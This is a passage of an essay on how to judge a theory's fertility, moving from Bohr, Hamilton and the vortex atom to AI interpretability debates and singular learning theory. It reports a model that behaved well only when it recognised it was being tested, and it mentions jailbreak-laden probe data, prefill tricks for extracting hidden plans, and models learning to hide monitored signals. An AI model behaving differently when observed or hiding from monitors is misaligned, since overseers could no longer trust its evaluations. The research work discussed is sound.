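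Ernan McMullin, a philosopher and historian of science, looked at how a theory copes with results that it did not predict. He called a theory fertile if it suggests the changes that it turns out to need. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, an electron circles a nucleus so heavy that it stays still. For helium atoms with only one electron left, the model implied that certain frequencies of light should be exactly 4 times those of matching lines in hydrogen, but measurements gave 4.0016. Bohr had left out the slight motion of the nucleus. Including it divides each frequency by 1 + m/M, where m is the electron's mass and M the mass of the nucleus. Hydrogen's nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and helium's is about 7,294 times as heavy, so the ratio becomes

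4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) = 4.0016

Bohr got this number by dropping the simplifying assumption that the nucleus is infinitely heavy. No real nucleus is, so he did not have to invent anything. McMullin argued that if a theory can keep improving as scientists remove its simplifications, it has probably got something right about the world.

Nolan (1999), in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, replies that room for improvement is an odd thing to praise. In Nolan's view, a theory's prospects are valuable only for what they might bring, like a lottery ticket. Schindler, in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, thinks that fertility is a real virtue but finds that even Bohr's atom, McMullin's favourite example, doesn't fit McMullin's account of it. Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits to the model to explain a double line in hydrogen's spectrum, not to correct a simplification,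 and he still considered circular orbits the most likely. The later idea that electrons spin didn't correct a simplification in the original model either. Schindler concludes that Bohr's model did have some capacity to absorb new evidence without contrivance, but that it is still unclear what this capacity consists of.

Funders face a more basic difficulty because a new frame can have only potential fertility. McMullin distinguished this from the fertility a theory has already shown, which was his main interest.

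Chris Haufe's book *Fruitfulness* (2024) calls a new frame fruitful when it unexpectedly produces several families of solvable problems. For example, the methods Newton used for the elliptical orbits of planets also work for bodies on parabolas and hyperbolas. According to Haufe, scientists value a frame much more for letting them set up problems they can solve than for being true.

Schindler and Duerr (2025), in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, object that the book hardly explains what makes a problem solvable, and that it largely leaves the scientific community to agree on whether an analogy is apt. Kuehn (2026), in *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness*, is more sympathetic but thinks Haufe goes too far when he suggests that scientists aren't interested in solutions, since the point of a solvable problem is to solve it. The vortex atom is another difficulty for Haufe, because it gave mathematicians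 solvable problems for about twenty years and the scientific community was happy to work on them.

Recent work on pursuit-worthiness treats choosing which theory to develop as an investment. Duerr and Fischer recommend weighing what a theory might achieve against the effort of developing it. The possible gains include by-products, such as a new technique of calculation, that are useful even if the theory fails. The best investments produce something useful whatever the outcome. From the 1980s, for example, physicists expected collisions at the Large Hadron Collider to be informative whether they revealed the Higgs boson or ruled it out. A theory takes less effort to develop if it is simple or resembles something researchers already know how to handle.

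Duerr and Fischer offer no formula for this weighing and accept that competent, impartial people may disagree. Even a familiar virtue like simplicity is ambiguous. Copernicus explained the planets' backward motion much more simply than Ptolemy did, but calculating a planet's position was about as hard in either system. In *Sins of inquiry* (2022), DiMarco and Khalifa instead criticize research that breaks the norms for asking and answering questions. Duerr and Fischer answer that this doesn't help anyone choose among projects that all have some faults.

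In their own method, evaluators are supposed to adjust the weight they give to each virtue until the weights fit their judgements of exemplary theories. But Duerr and Fischer expect most people to choose uncontroversial exemplars, such as Bohr's atom and general relativity. These are all successes, so the adjustment can't show whether failed theories had the same virtues.

### Seven signs and seven cases

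These accounts, together with the earlier cases, suggest seven signs that people could have looked for at the time:

- The frame translates exactly into the accepted theory and back.
- It needs fewer independent assumptions than its rivals.
- It poses definite problems that other people can solve.
- It has produced results that surprised the people who found them.
- It has spread to a second subject.
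- Its supporters can name the piece that is missing.
- It resists being bent to fit any outcome.

The table applies each sign to four frames that proved fruitful and three that became dead ends in their original fields. Each column heading gives a year when the outcome was still open. For Shannon, the open question was whether anyone would find practical codes close to his limit.

| Sign | Hamilton, 1900 | Copernicus, 1600 | Kinetic theory, 1859 | Shannon, 1970 | Vortex atom, 1885 | Catastrophe theory, 1976 | S-matrix bootstrap, 1965 |
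|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | Yes | Partly | No | No older theory | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fewer assumptions | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solvable problems | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surprising results | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Second subject | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Named missing piece | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
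| Resists bending | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

Many of these entries are debatable. If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half, Shannon gets 6, Hamilton, the vortex atom and catastrophe theory get 5 each, the bootstrap gets 4.5, and Copernicus and the kinetic theory get 4 each. The fruitful frames average 4.75 and the dead ends 4.83, so a funder who added up the signs would have done no better than chance.

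Having few assumptions did not distinguish the fruitful frames from the dead ends. All three dead ends had few assumptions, especially the vortex atom, which explained every element with a single fluid. Among the fruitful frames, Hamilton's kept all of Newton's assumptions, and Copernicus's tied the planets' distances together but used more circles than Ptolemy's.

Having solvable problems doesn't separate fruitful frames from dead ends either, because the vortex atom had plenty and Bernoulli's theory of gases had very few for a century. Lakatos's complaint about Carnap suggests a stricter test, which is whether people learn anything from the answers about the subject the frame was meant to explain. Engineers could measure how close each new code came to Shannon's limit, but vortex theorists had no comparable measure for hydrogen, and most of their answers were about fluids. This test counts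 against the vortex atom and catastrophe theory's models of behaviour, but not against the bootstrap, whose calculations were about real particles.

A frame can also spread to a second subject superficially, so it is more informative to ask whether specialists in that subject got a result they could check. Hamilton developed his method for light before he applied it to mechanics. In 1832 he used it to predict that a narrow beam entering certain crystals in a particular direction spreads out into a hollow cone, and Humphrey Lloyd observed the cone within months. Catastrophe theory spread to more subjects, but often people only used it to redescribe what they already knew. Even Shannon complained in 1956 that information theory had become a bandwagon. Catastrophe theory could produce checkable results in optics and the buckling of structures, but not for aggression in dogs or stock-market crashes,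 and it survived roughly where it could produce them.

Being able to name a missing piece helps in planning research, but the piece may not exist. Kelvin knew he needed a proof that vortex rings are stable, and eventually concluded that they aren't. Christopher Zeeman never found the function that his models of the brain required. Shannon was in a better position because he had proved that his missing codes exist. Nobody in 1834 could have named Planck's constant as the piece missing from Hamilton's mechanics.

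Surprising results are a slightly better sign, but they can mislead. J. J. Thomson's limit of six vortices seemed to match the chemistry of the time. Sommerfeld's 1916 formula correctly gave the splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines, although it assumed definite electron orbits, which do not exist. The historian Helge Kragh, whom Schindler quotes, attributes this success to "some sort of historical magic". Surprises can also come too late to serve as a sign. Maxwell's 1860 result on the friction of gases was both the kinetic theory's first great surprise and the first important thing it made possible.

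An exact translation is worth having for a different reason. A frame that translates completely into an accepted theory can't be wrong where that theory is right, though it is quite likely to be useless. In 1894, Heinrich Hertz published a version of mechanics that replaced forces with hidden moving masses and was supposed to recover the familiar results. Physicists admired it but hardly used it. None of the three dead ends in the table is an equivalent reformulation, so we can't tell from the table how often such reformulations prove useless.

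The fruitful frames differed from the dead ends most clearly in how hard they were to adjust to fit any result. If a frame that only partly resisted adjustment counts as failing this test, the test classifies six of the seven cases correctly. The exception is Copernicus, who could adjust his small circles. No code can beat Shannon's limit, and Hamilton's equations could not be made to disagree with Newton's. By contrast, a catastrophe model of a dog was compatible with almost any level of fear at which the dog might run. The bootstrap was hard to adjust in principle, but physicists could impose only a few of its conditions at a time, so a wrong answer could always be due to the conditions they had left out.

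This sign is awkward to use because a rigid frame can't easily be adjusted to explain away its failures. In 1876 August Kundt and Emil Warburg found a specific heat ratio of about 1.67 for mercury vapour, as the kinetic theory requires for single atoms. But many physicists thought Ludwig Boltzmann's solution for air, which ruled out vibrations, was contrived, and in 1900 Lord Rayleigh still insisted that two atoms remain two atoms however stiffly they are joined. Someone who counted unexplained failures in the 1890s would have marked the kinetic theory down for the same rigidity that made its successes impressive. A penalty for contrived changes would also have counted against Boltzmann's solution, which quantum theory later supported.

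### Luck outside the frame

Whether these frames proved fruitful depended partly on developments outside them. Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's observations, which Tycho had not made to help Copernicus. Robert Gallager's codes needed computers far cheaper than those of 1960. Hamilton's mechanics needed experiments on radiation and atoms that began decades after his death. The bootstrap's later success depended on fast computers and on a theory of critical points that physicists developed for other reasons.

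People could have foreseen some of this luck. In 1971 it was reasonable to expect computing to get cheaper. Astronomers in 1543 could hope for better instruments, but not for an observer as patient as Tycho to use them. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted quantum data. Waiting for a known trend to continue is much more likely to succeed than waiting for an unknown discovery. Naming the missing piece is useful after all, because it shows which kind of wait a frame requires.

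Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, argues that people should compare criteria of pursuit-worthiness against several possible futures of science, because each criterion accounts for only some of them. A physicist applying this to Hamilton's mechanics in 1900 would have asked what use it would have if Newton's laws failed inside atoms or somewhere else. This might have made Hamilton's mechanics seem slightly more worth pursuing, but it would also have done so for any other formulation of mechanics, since any of them might have been the one physicists needed.

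### How much seven cases can show

Six right out of seven is weak evidence for a sign, because with seven signs, one could have done that well by chance. If each sign marked every case "yes" or "no" at random, a given sign would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting at least six of the seven cases right. The chance that at least one of the seven signs would do so is about 36%. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because the signs were chosen, and "partly" was counted as "no", after the outcomes were known.

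Laudan had the same difficulty. He tested his theory of rationality against seven judgments he considered obvious, such as that it was rational by 1800 to prefer Newton's mechanics to Aristotle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a great many theories, including silly ones, would fit so few cases.

The seven frames in the table are also unusual in that able scientists took all of them seriously, probably in part because they were economical and offered problems to solve. Signs like these may therefore be useful for weeding out hopeless ideas but not for telling the best dead ends from the successes. Height, similarly, has a large effect on who becomes a professional basketball player but a much smaller one on which professionals win.

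Even the best sign, resistance to adjustment, depends on when someone checks for it. In 1867 the vortex atom resisted adjustment as well as any theory in physics, and Maxwell praised it for that. By 1896 its supporters were changing the shape of the vortices to save it. If the table had used 1867 for the vortex atom, the sign would have been wrong in two of the seven cases. The useful warning was that the theory became easier to adjust over those thirty years, which people could have noticed only by checking it repeatedly.

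## Should theory show a use first, or understanding first?

Supporters of the affordance-first criterion think AI alignment researchers could end up like the vortex theorists, solving problem after problem without learning anything about their real subject.

One case for showing a use first comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Neel Nanda's team there had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and would judge its work by tasks with measurable results. The argument for the change is that researchers easily fool themselves, and such tasks correct them. Another argument is that useful practice has often preceded theory in the past.

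Interpretability researchers can run experiments whenever they like, which people in agent foundations mostly can't. If interpretability researchers still misjudged their progress, agent foundations theorists have more reason to worry about misjudging their own.

### A year spent on sparse autoencoders

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, or activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite one of these lists, h, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

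ĥ = b + Dz

Here D holds the dictionary's entries, b is a constant, and z gives the amount of each entry, which is nearly always zero. The autoencoder is trained to bring ĥ close to h while using few entries. Researchers hoped that each entry would match one concept. A word in a French recipe might then break down into "French", "cooking" and "part of a list", and anyone could see what the model was representing.

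The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on the technique, which had become popular after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper of October 2023. The team designed autoencoders that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of entries, but nobody knew how useful the improvement was. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but looked unattainable, and the team could not tell how small the error had to be for the dictionary to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week as the announcement, Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year.

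Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then looked for tasks that an autoencoder should do better than existing tools, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples. The probe can end up relying on accidental patterns in those examples, such as punctuation. A probe that uses only a few meaningful dictionary entries should be less prone to this, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests.

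They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 harmful and harmless requests, some with tricks for getting around a chatbot's refusals. They then tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with new tricks. Some of the harmless test requests quoted a harmful text but only asked the chatbot to repeat it in capitals. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar requests. A probe with one dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about twenty entries could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests, where it was expected to do better. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

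Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test of autoencoder probes on 113 datasets. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they picked the best of several standard methods, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the results. They found no consistent advantage, even when the examples were few, unevenly split between categories, or mislabelled.

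At first, the autoencoder probes looked promising when they used every word of a text. They won on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2%, but the standard methods were still using only the last word. Against a method that also used every word, the figure fell to 8.7%. Subhash and Josh, the two lead authors, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were repeatedly misled by good results for autoencoders, which disappeared when they looked hard for a strong competitor.

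Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers studying why models make up facts came across entries that become active when a model recognizes a person or thing it knows about. Simpler tools worked better when researchers already had a concept in mind. The DeepMind team cut back its work on autoencoders because it thought the benefits didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

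A 2025 safety check at Anthropic gave a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts.

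### How much the episode proves

The autoencoder episode is good evidence that capable researchers can misjudge their progress. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that in several settings, entries from untrained networks scored about as well on common measures of understandability as entries from trained ones.

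But measurement alone did not protect the DeepMind team. It had a precise measure of reconstruction error from the start, but that measure was not connected to anything the team wanted. The team now looks for tasks where success would persuade it that it had come closer to its real goal.

The conclusion about autoencoders themselves is less certain. One reader of Subhash and Josh's account pointed out that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in these comparisons. A model may have no entry for "the second sentence follows from the first". A linear probe can then combine many weak clues into an answer, which a probe limited to a few entries can't do. Another commenter accepted that the results matter little to people who only want autoencoders for discovery, but had hoped the technique would be more broadly useful.

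Later results are mixed. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier autoencoders on one standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), autoencoders matched a strong conventional method for controlling a model's behaviour, after earlier tests had found them far behind. The researchers had changed how they chose the labels describing what each entry means. Some of the earlier failure was therefore fixable, and a funder who had treated the first tests as final would have missed that.

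### When a task drifts away from its goal

A common objection to measurable tasks is that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). This is the main worry in *balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision*, which otherwise supports the change of direction, and the DeepMind team raises it too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every serious deception. The team proposes remembering the larger goal and changing the task when success at it no longer means progress toward that goal.

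Most coding theorists pursued the wrong goal for two decades, but they could discover this because Claude Shannon's formula let them calculate how far they were from the limit. Alignment researchers have no such formula, so they must judge how closely a task on today's models resembles a future danger. Because that judgement is partly theoretical, the affordance-first criterion still requires some theory.

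A method can also work for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing what looked like its internal representation of a concept. The edit worked through a route the model had not been using, so the researchers could control the answer without learning how the model normally reached it. The Sonnet result may have a similar problem, although the DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely. The difference the researchers subtracted might have been mixed up with concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal.

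A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that measurable tasks will gradually crowd out understanding. Looking inside a model is slow and expensive, and research that does it must compete on the same tasks with methods that don't. Only the projects that win will survive, whether or not anybody learned anything from them.

The DeepMind team answers that a task can test understanding directly. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. In another exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The team's reply is fair because it only requires a prediction that could fail. But the second exercise also illustrates the original objection. The colleagues had access to the training documents,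 and a few were obviously suspicious, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever search. The team doubts that such a search would work on a real case.

### Engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, argues from Thomas Kuhn's account of paradigms that researchers should find out which problems people in other camps think are important, and solve one. Kuhn held that a paradigm wins by solving problems that the whole group already considers urgent. Kwa thinks some people misread Kuhn when they infer that, because alignment has no paradigm yet, researchers should spend much of their time explaining their frames to one another.

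Hermann Minkowski's spacetime spread in roughly this way, by shortening calculations that physicists already needed. But Kwa concedes that researchers must first develop a frame far enough to solve something, and sets no limit on how long that may take. Developing Daniel Bernoulli's theory of gases that far took about 120 years.

The steam engine gives stronger support to the affordance-first side, because the machine came long before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a design that used much less coal in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish a general theory of heat engines until 1824, and hardly any engineers read it. By about 1840, the best pumping engines in Cornwall needed roughly a tenth as much coal as Newcomen's for the same work. Their builders achieved this by trial and error and by comparing published performance figures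 for each engine.

Carnot wanted to know how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, a question that engines themselves had raised. In its modern form, the answer is that the largest possible fraction is

1 − T₂/T₁

where T₁ is the temperature of the hot part of the engine and T₂ that of the cold part, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. The formula applies to any working fluid, so replacing steam with something else could not raise the limit. Engineers had to widen the gap in temperature instead. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel began from Carnot's theory in designing a new engine. Like Shannon's limit, Carnot's showed people what was worth trying, but Carnot had the advantage of a century of working machines to think about.

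The steam engine has limits as a guide to alignment. Newcomen's engine used air pressure to push a piston into a partial vacuum. Natural philosophers had studied air pressure and vacuums since the 1640s, although it is unclear how much Newcomen knew of their work. More importantly, when boilers exploded and killed people, engineers could learn from the failures and build better ones. Many people who work on alignment fear that a failure by a very capable AI system could be irreversible. If they are right, the steam engine is a poor model for the most dangerous part of the problem, even if it fits the rest well.

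### Advances that nobody could have planned

In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chooses projects. The team starts from an account of how the work could help advanced AI go well, and it wants results within about ten years. Ngo expects this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Ngo wrote that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the greatest breakthroughs will change the world, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories.

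Newton is a weak example, because people already knew that better mechanics could help sailors find their longitude at sea. A sailor who knows the local time and the time at Greenwich can work out the ship's longitude, since the Earth turns 15° an hour. The Moon can serve as the Greenwich clock because it moves against the stars by about its own width each hour, but this requires very accurate predictions of its position. If the predicted position is wrong by one minute of arc, the clock is wrong by about two minutes and the ship's longitude by about half a degree, or 30 nautical miles at the equator.

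Charles II founded the observatory at Greenwich in 1675 to help sailors find their longitude, twelve years before Newton published the *Principia*. Newton later worked hard on the Moon's motion, but sailors did not have a regular supply of sufficiently accurate lunar tables until 1767. A funder in 1687 could have named an important use for Newton's mechanics, but would have been badly wrong to expect it within ten years. Longitude was a tiny part of what mechanics eventually made possible, so Ngo is right that nobody could have foreseen most of the benefits. However, the affordance-first criterion requires only one foreseeable benefit.

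Darwin is a better example. Breeders had been selecting animals and plants for centuries, and *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave them little they could do differently. Nobody then could have named later uses, such as anticipating how bacteria become resistant to drugs. But the theory led to testable predictions. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and suggested that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described one in 1903. A funder who asked for testable predictions would have supported Darwin, but one who asked for a practical plan would not have. The DeepMind team asks for both, but Ngo's argument mainly counts against asking for a plan.

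David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, uses Galileo as his example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In Bau's account, Galileo showed the Venetian Senate distant ships through a telescope and had his salary doubled, then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical value to find. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, since Galileo hoped to inform the great debates of the time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. A few years later, Galileo was also trying to sell Spain a method for finding longitude from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. The telescope came from spectacle makers, so the story shows curiosity and practical craft helping each other.

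In interpretability, too, some findings have proved useful only later, though the delays were much shorter. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should be judged by whether its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. But they also defend exploratory work, citing a 2021 study that recommended no particular action. The study described certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores values under keys. By the following year, other researchers had used this idea to edit individual facts in a model. Chris Potts gives several more examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, including the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. That discovery led to better designs for a rival kind of network.

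The DeepMind team accepts much of this. It thinks undirected exploration may well produce the most important insights, and that some of the field should pursue it. But it believes researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. It advises exploring for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the insight.

The DeepMind team also describes a project that succeeded without following this advice. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic asked what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character, which suggested a way to make the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team admits that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a task. It attributes the success partly to good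 taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

### Whether current models are informative

A second argument for putting understanding first is that today's AI systems may not show what matters in stronger ones. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair says the field lacks experiments partly because the powerful agents it studies do not exist yet and would be far too dangerous to build just for a test. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks AI researchers already know the basic laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out their consequences. In his view, more data would not help much because researchers do not yet understand the information they have.

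Altair compares this with cosmology, where nobody can experiment on the universe, and with nuclear physics, where the first reactions and explosions mostly went as planned. But cosmologists rely on very precise observations, and the physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 had tested more than a dozen smaller assemblies that autumn. Theory could go badly wrong where measurements were missing. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. The comparison therefore supports Altair only in part, because it shows people managing without experiments on the complete system, but not without data about its parts.

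One of Altair's critics made a similar point about agents. Humans are agents, and current AI models are agents to some degree and easy to test. If a theory can't explain anything about either, the critic argued, there is little reason to trust it about a much stronger system. Altair told another sceptic that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This brings Altair closer to Nanda, since both then want the theory tested and disagree about how soon. But it is hard to reconcile with Altair's claim that current models don't display the phenomenon in question.

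Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for seeking deep understanding through experiments. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, but Gao disagrees. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares purely practical methods to fixing software by switching settings until it works. The fix may last, but nobody knows what will break it. Advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so Gao wants knowledge that carries over to it, or at least gives some warning before a method fails.

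Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks outside tests. Researchers can remove everything from a model except the parts that supposedly explain a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 the explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than 1,500 channels, spread over two dozen components with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trains new models that are easier to understand, whereas the older study took apart an existing one. Every existing method also still scores zero on the strictest tests.

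One critic replied that people can't fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. The critic saw no clear difference between ambitious and pragmatic work if the goal is only a more reliable partial explanation. Another reader defended ambitious work, arguing that practical methods are limited because once developers use a signal inside a model to catch bad behaviour, training may teach the model to hide that signal.

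The DeepMind team expects that, if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will look fairly similar to current models. The team points out that otherwise nearly all experimental safety research is in trouble, not just its own. People who disagree about this similarity trust different results. For example, researchers can get current models to reveal secrets by starting an answer for them, such as "My secret plan is", and letting them continue. One commenter expects this to stop working as models learn to notice it, and suggests testing it now on a model that has been taught about the trick. A team member replied that such artificial models are good for narrow questions like this one, but that exploring them more generally is unlikely to reveal much about real systems.

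Models that recognize when they are being tested offer some evidence for both sides. People had predicted this behaviour for years on theoretical grounds, while existing models showed at most faint signs of it. Someone who studied only those models would have had little reason to prepare for it. But the prediction did not include a remedy, and researchers found one in 2025, when they had a model that clearly behaved this way and could experiment on it.

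### Whether reducing part of the risk is enough

Ngo also complained that large parts of the AI safety field no longer try to solve alignment, and instead aim for small reductions in risk or for evidence that might persuade politicians. "Man, everyone sure seems to have given up," Ngo wrote, though the complaint was aimed less at Nanda's team than at others. Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, replied that some people simply believe incremental work can reduce the risk a great deal. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress happens incrementally, so people who expect incremental work to be enough should generally prefer it. Shah's examples include monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Such work might be what prevents a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that in advance.

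The history of technology partly supports Shah, since the weapons studied in Project Hindsight and the Cornish engines both improved through many small steps. But such steps can all depend on a few large ones, such as Newton's mechanics, which Hindsight did not count.

Ngo then stated the position more precisely, claiming that only principled, scientific work is reliably beneficial. With luck, engineering might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it could also do harm. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and doesn't believe that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. Among existing fields, Ngo is confident only in agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability.

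Shah found this combination of views strange. Suppose an improvement multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.5. If the chance of a good outcome is 1%, it rises to only about 1.5%, but if it is 50%, it rises to 60%. Someone who thinks the outcome is fairly open should therefore expect ordinary improvements to matter a lot. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as when people can barely tell which changes are improvements. Ngo's doubts about engineering come close to that exception. Shah answered that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that the work as a whole still reduces risk on average.

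Wei Dai, another participant, agreed that curiosity produces deep discoveries but questioned whether it is a safe guide. Dai suggested that, until recently, curiosity was also the main cause of progress in AI, and so of the danger that alignment researchers now face. People who follow their interests can do harm without noticing, and Dai suspects that an early interest in cryptocurrency may have been an example. Potts's case of induction heads fits this worry. The discovery proved useful by leading to a better network design, which may make AI more capable without making it safer.

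Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field set this aside when it began building ever larger networks and aiming for better scores on measurable tasks. On this account, the trouble came from too little curiosity. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make such a story fit in hindsight, and suggested checking whether researchers had been slow to take up deep learning because it explained so little about the mind, but had not looked into this. Even if the story is right, it doesn't fully answer Dai's concern, because a better understanding of intelligence could also help people build more powerful systems.

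## What alignment theories have enabled so far

Either criterion's support for alignment theory would depend partly on what the theory has already produced. The table compares five frames. Statisticians and physicists developed two of them, singular learning theory and computational mechanics, for their own purposes, and alignment researchers adopted them later. The other three came out of alignment research.

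| Frame | Stated | What it redescribes | Main result for AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | about 2000 | Learning, as a contest between simple and accurate solutions | A measurement that marks stages in a network's training |
| Computational mechanics | 1989 | Prediction, as keeping track of a hidden state | Correct predictions of patterns inside language models |
| Logical induction | 2016 | Mathematical beliefs, as prices in a market | Proof that a slow algorithm has many good properties |
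| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | Uncertainty, as a set of probabilities instead of one | An efficient learner for one special case |
| Natural abstractions | about 2020 | Concepts, as summaries that different minds would share | Theorems on when two minds' concepts must match |

### Singular learning theory

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the parameters is best and that the loss rises in every direction away from it. Neural networks break this assumption because many changes to their parameters don't affect their outputs. For example, doubling one weight and halving the next can cancel out. Around 2000 the mathematician Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out how learning behaves in such models.

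The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a setting where the loss is at a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, V shrinks with ε like this:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum cover a range of 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. The loss w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the range is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has a λ of d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters, and a low λ means a simple solution.

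Watanabe proved that a learner following Bayes's rule favours the region of settings with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 55 and 148, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 100,000 they are about 2,058 and 1,230, so it prefers the complex one. The switch comes at about 14,400 examples. If training a network resembles Bayesian learning, the network should therefore develop in stages.

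*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such stages in two small networks: a language model with about 3 million parameters, and a network with about 50,000 that learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The researchers estimated λ throughout training by sampling parameter values near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rose. They marked the start of a new stage wherever the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for changes in how the network worked.

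The researchers found five stages in each network's training. In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences, and by step 17,000 it had formed induction heads, which continue earlier patterns. The other network at first ignored the examples in its prompt, then learned to use them. Later it got worse at handling unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. They found no significant change in the last stage of either network.

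Eight matches out of ten are encouraging, and repeated training runs gave similar stages. But the researchers looked for the changes after drawing the boundaries, and they had many measures to choose from. In some stages λ fell, which the usual account of progress from simple to complex solutions doesn't explain. They also left establishing that changes in λ cause changes in the network to future work. The title of the 2025 journal version, as listed on ML Anthology's *Hoogland, Jesse* page, replaces "Drives" with "and".

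Hoogland and colleagues name René Thom's work as one of their inspirations, so an idea behind catastrophe theory has reappeared in a new subject. Every network has a loss function to analyze, whereas Christopher Zeeman's models of the brain came with no such function. Exact values of λ are still hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for quite simple networks, so researchers studying larger ones estimate λ by sampling.

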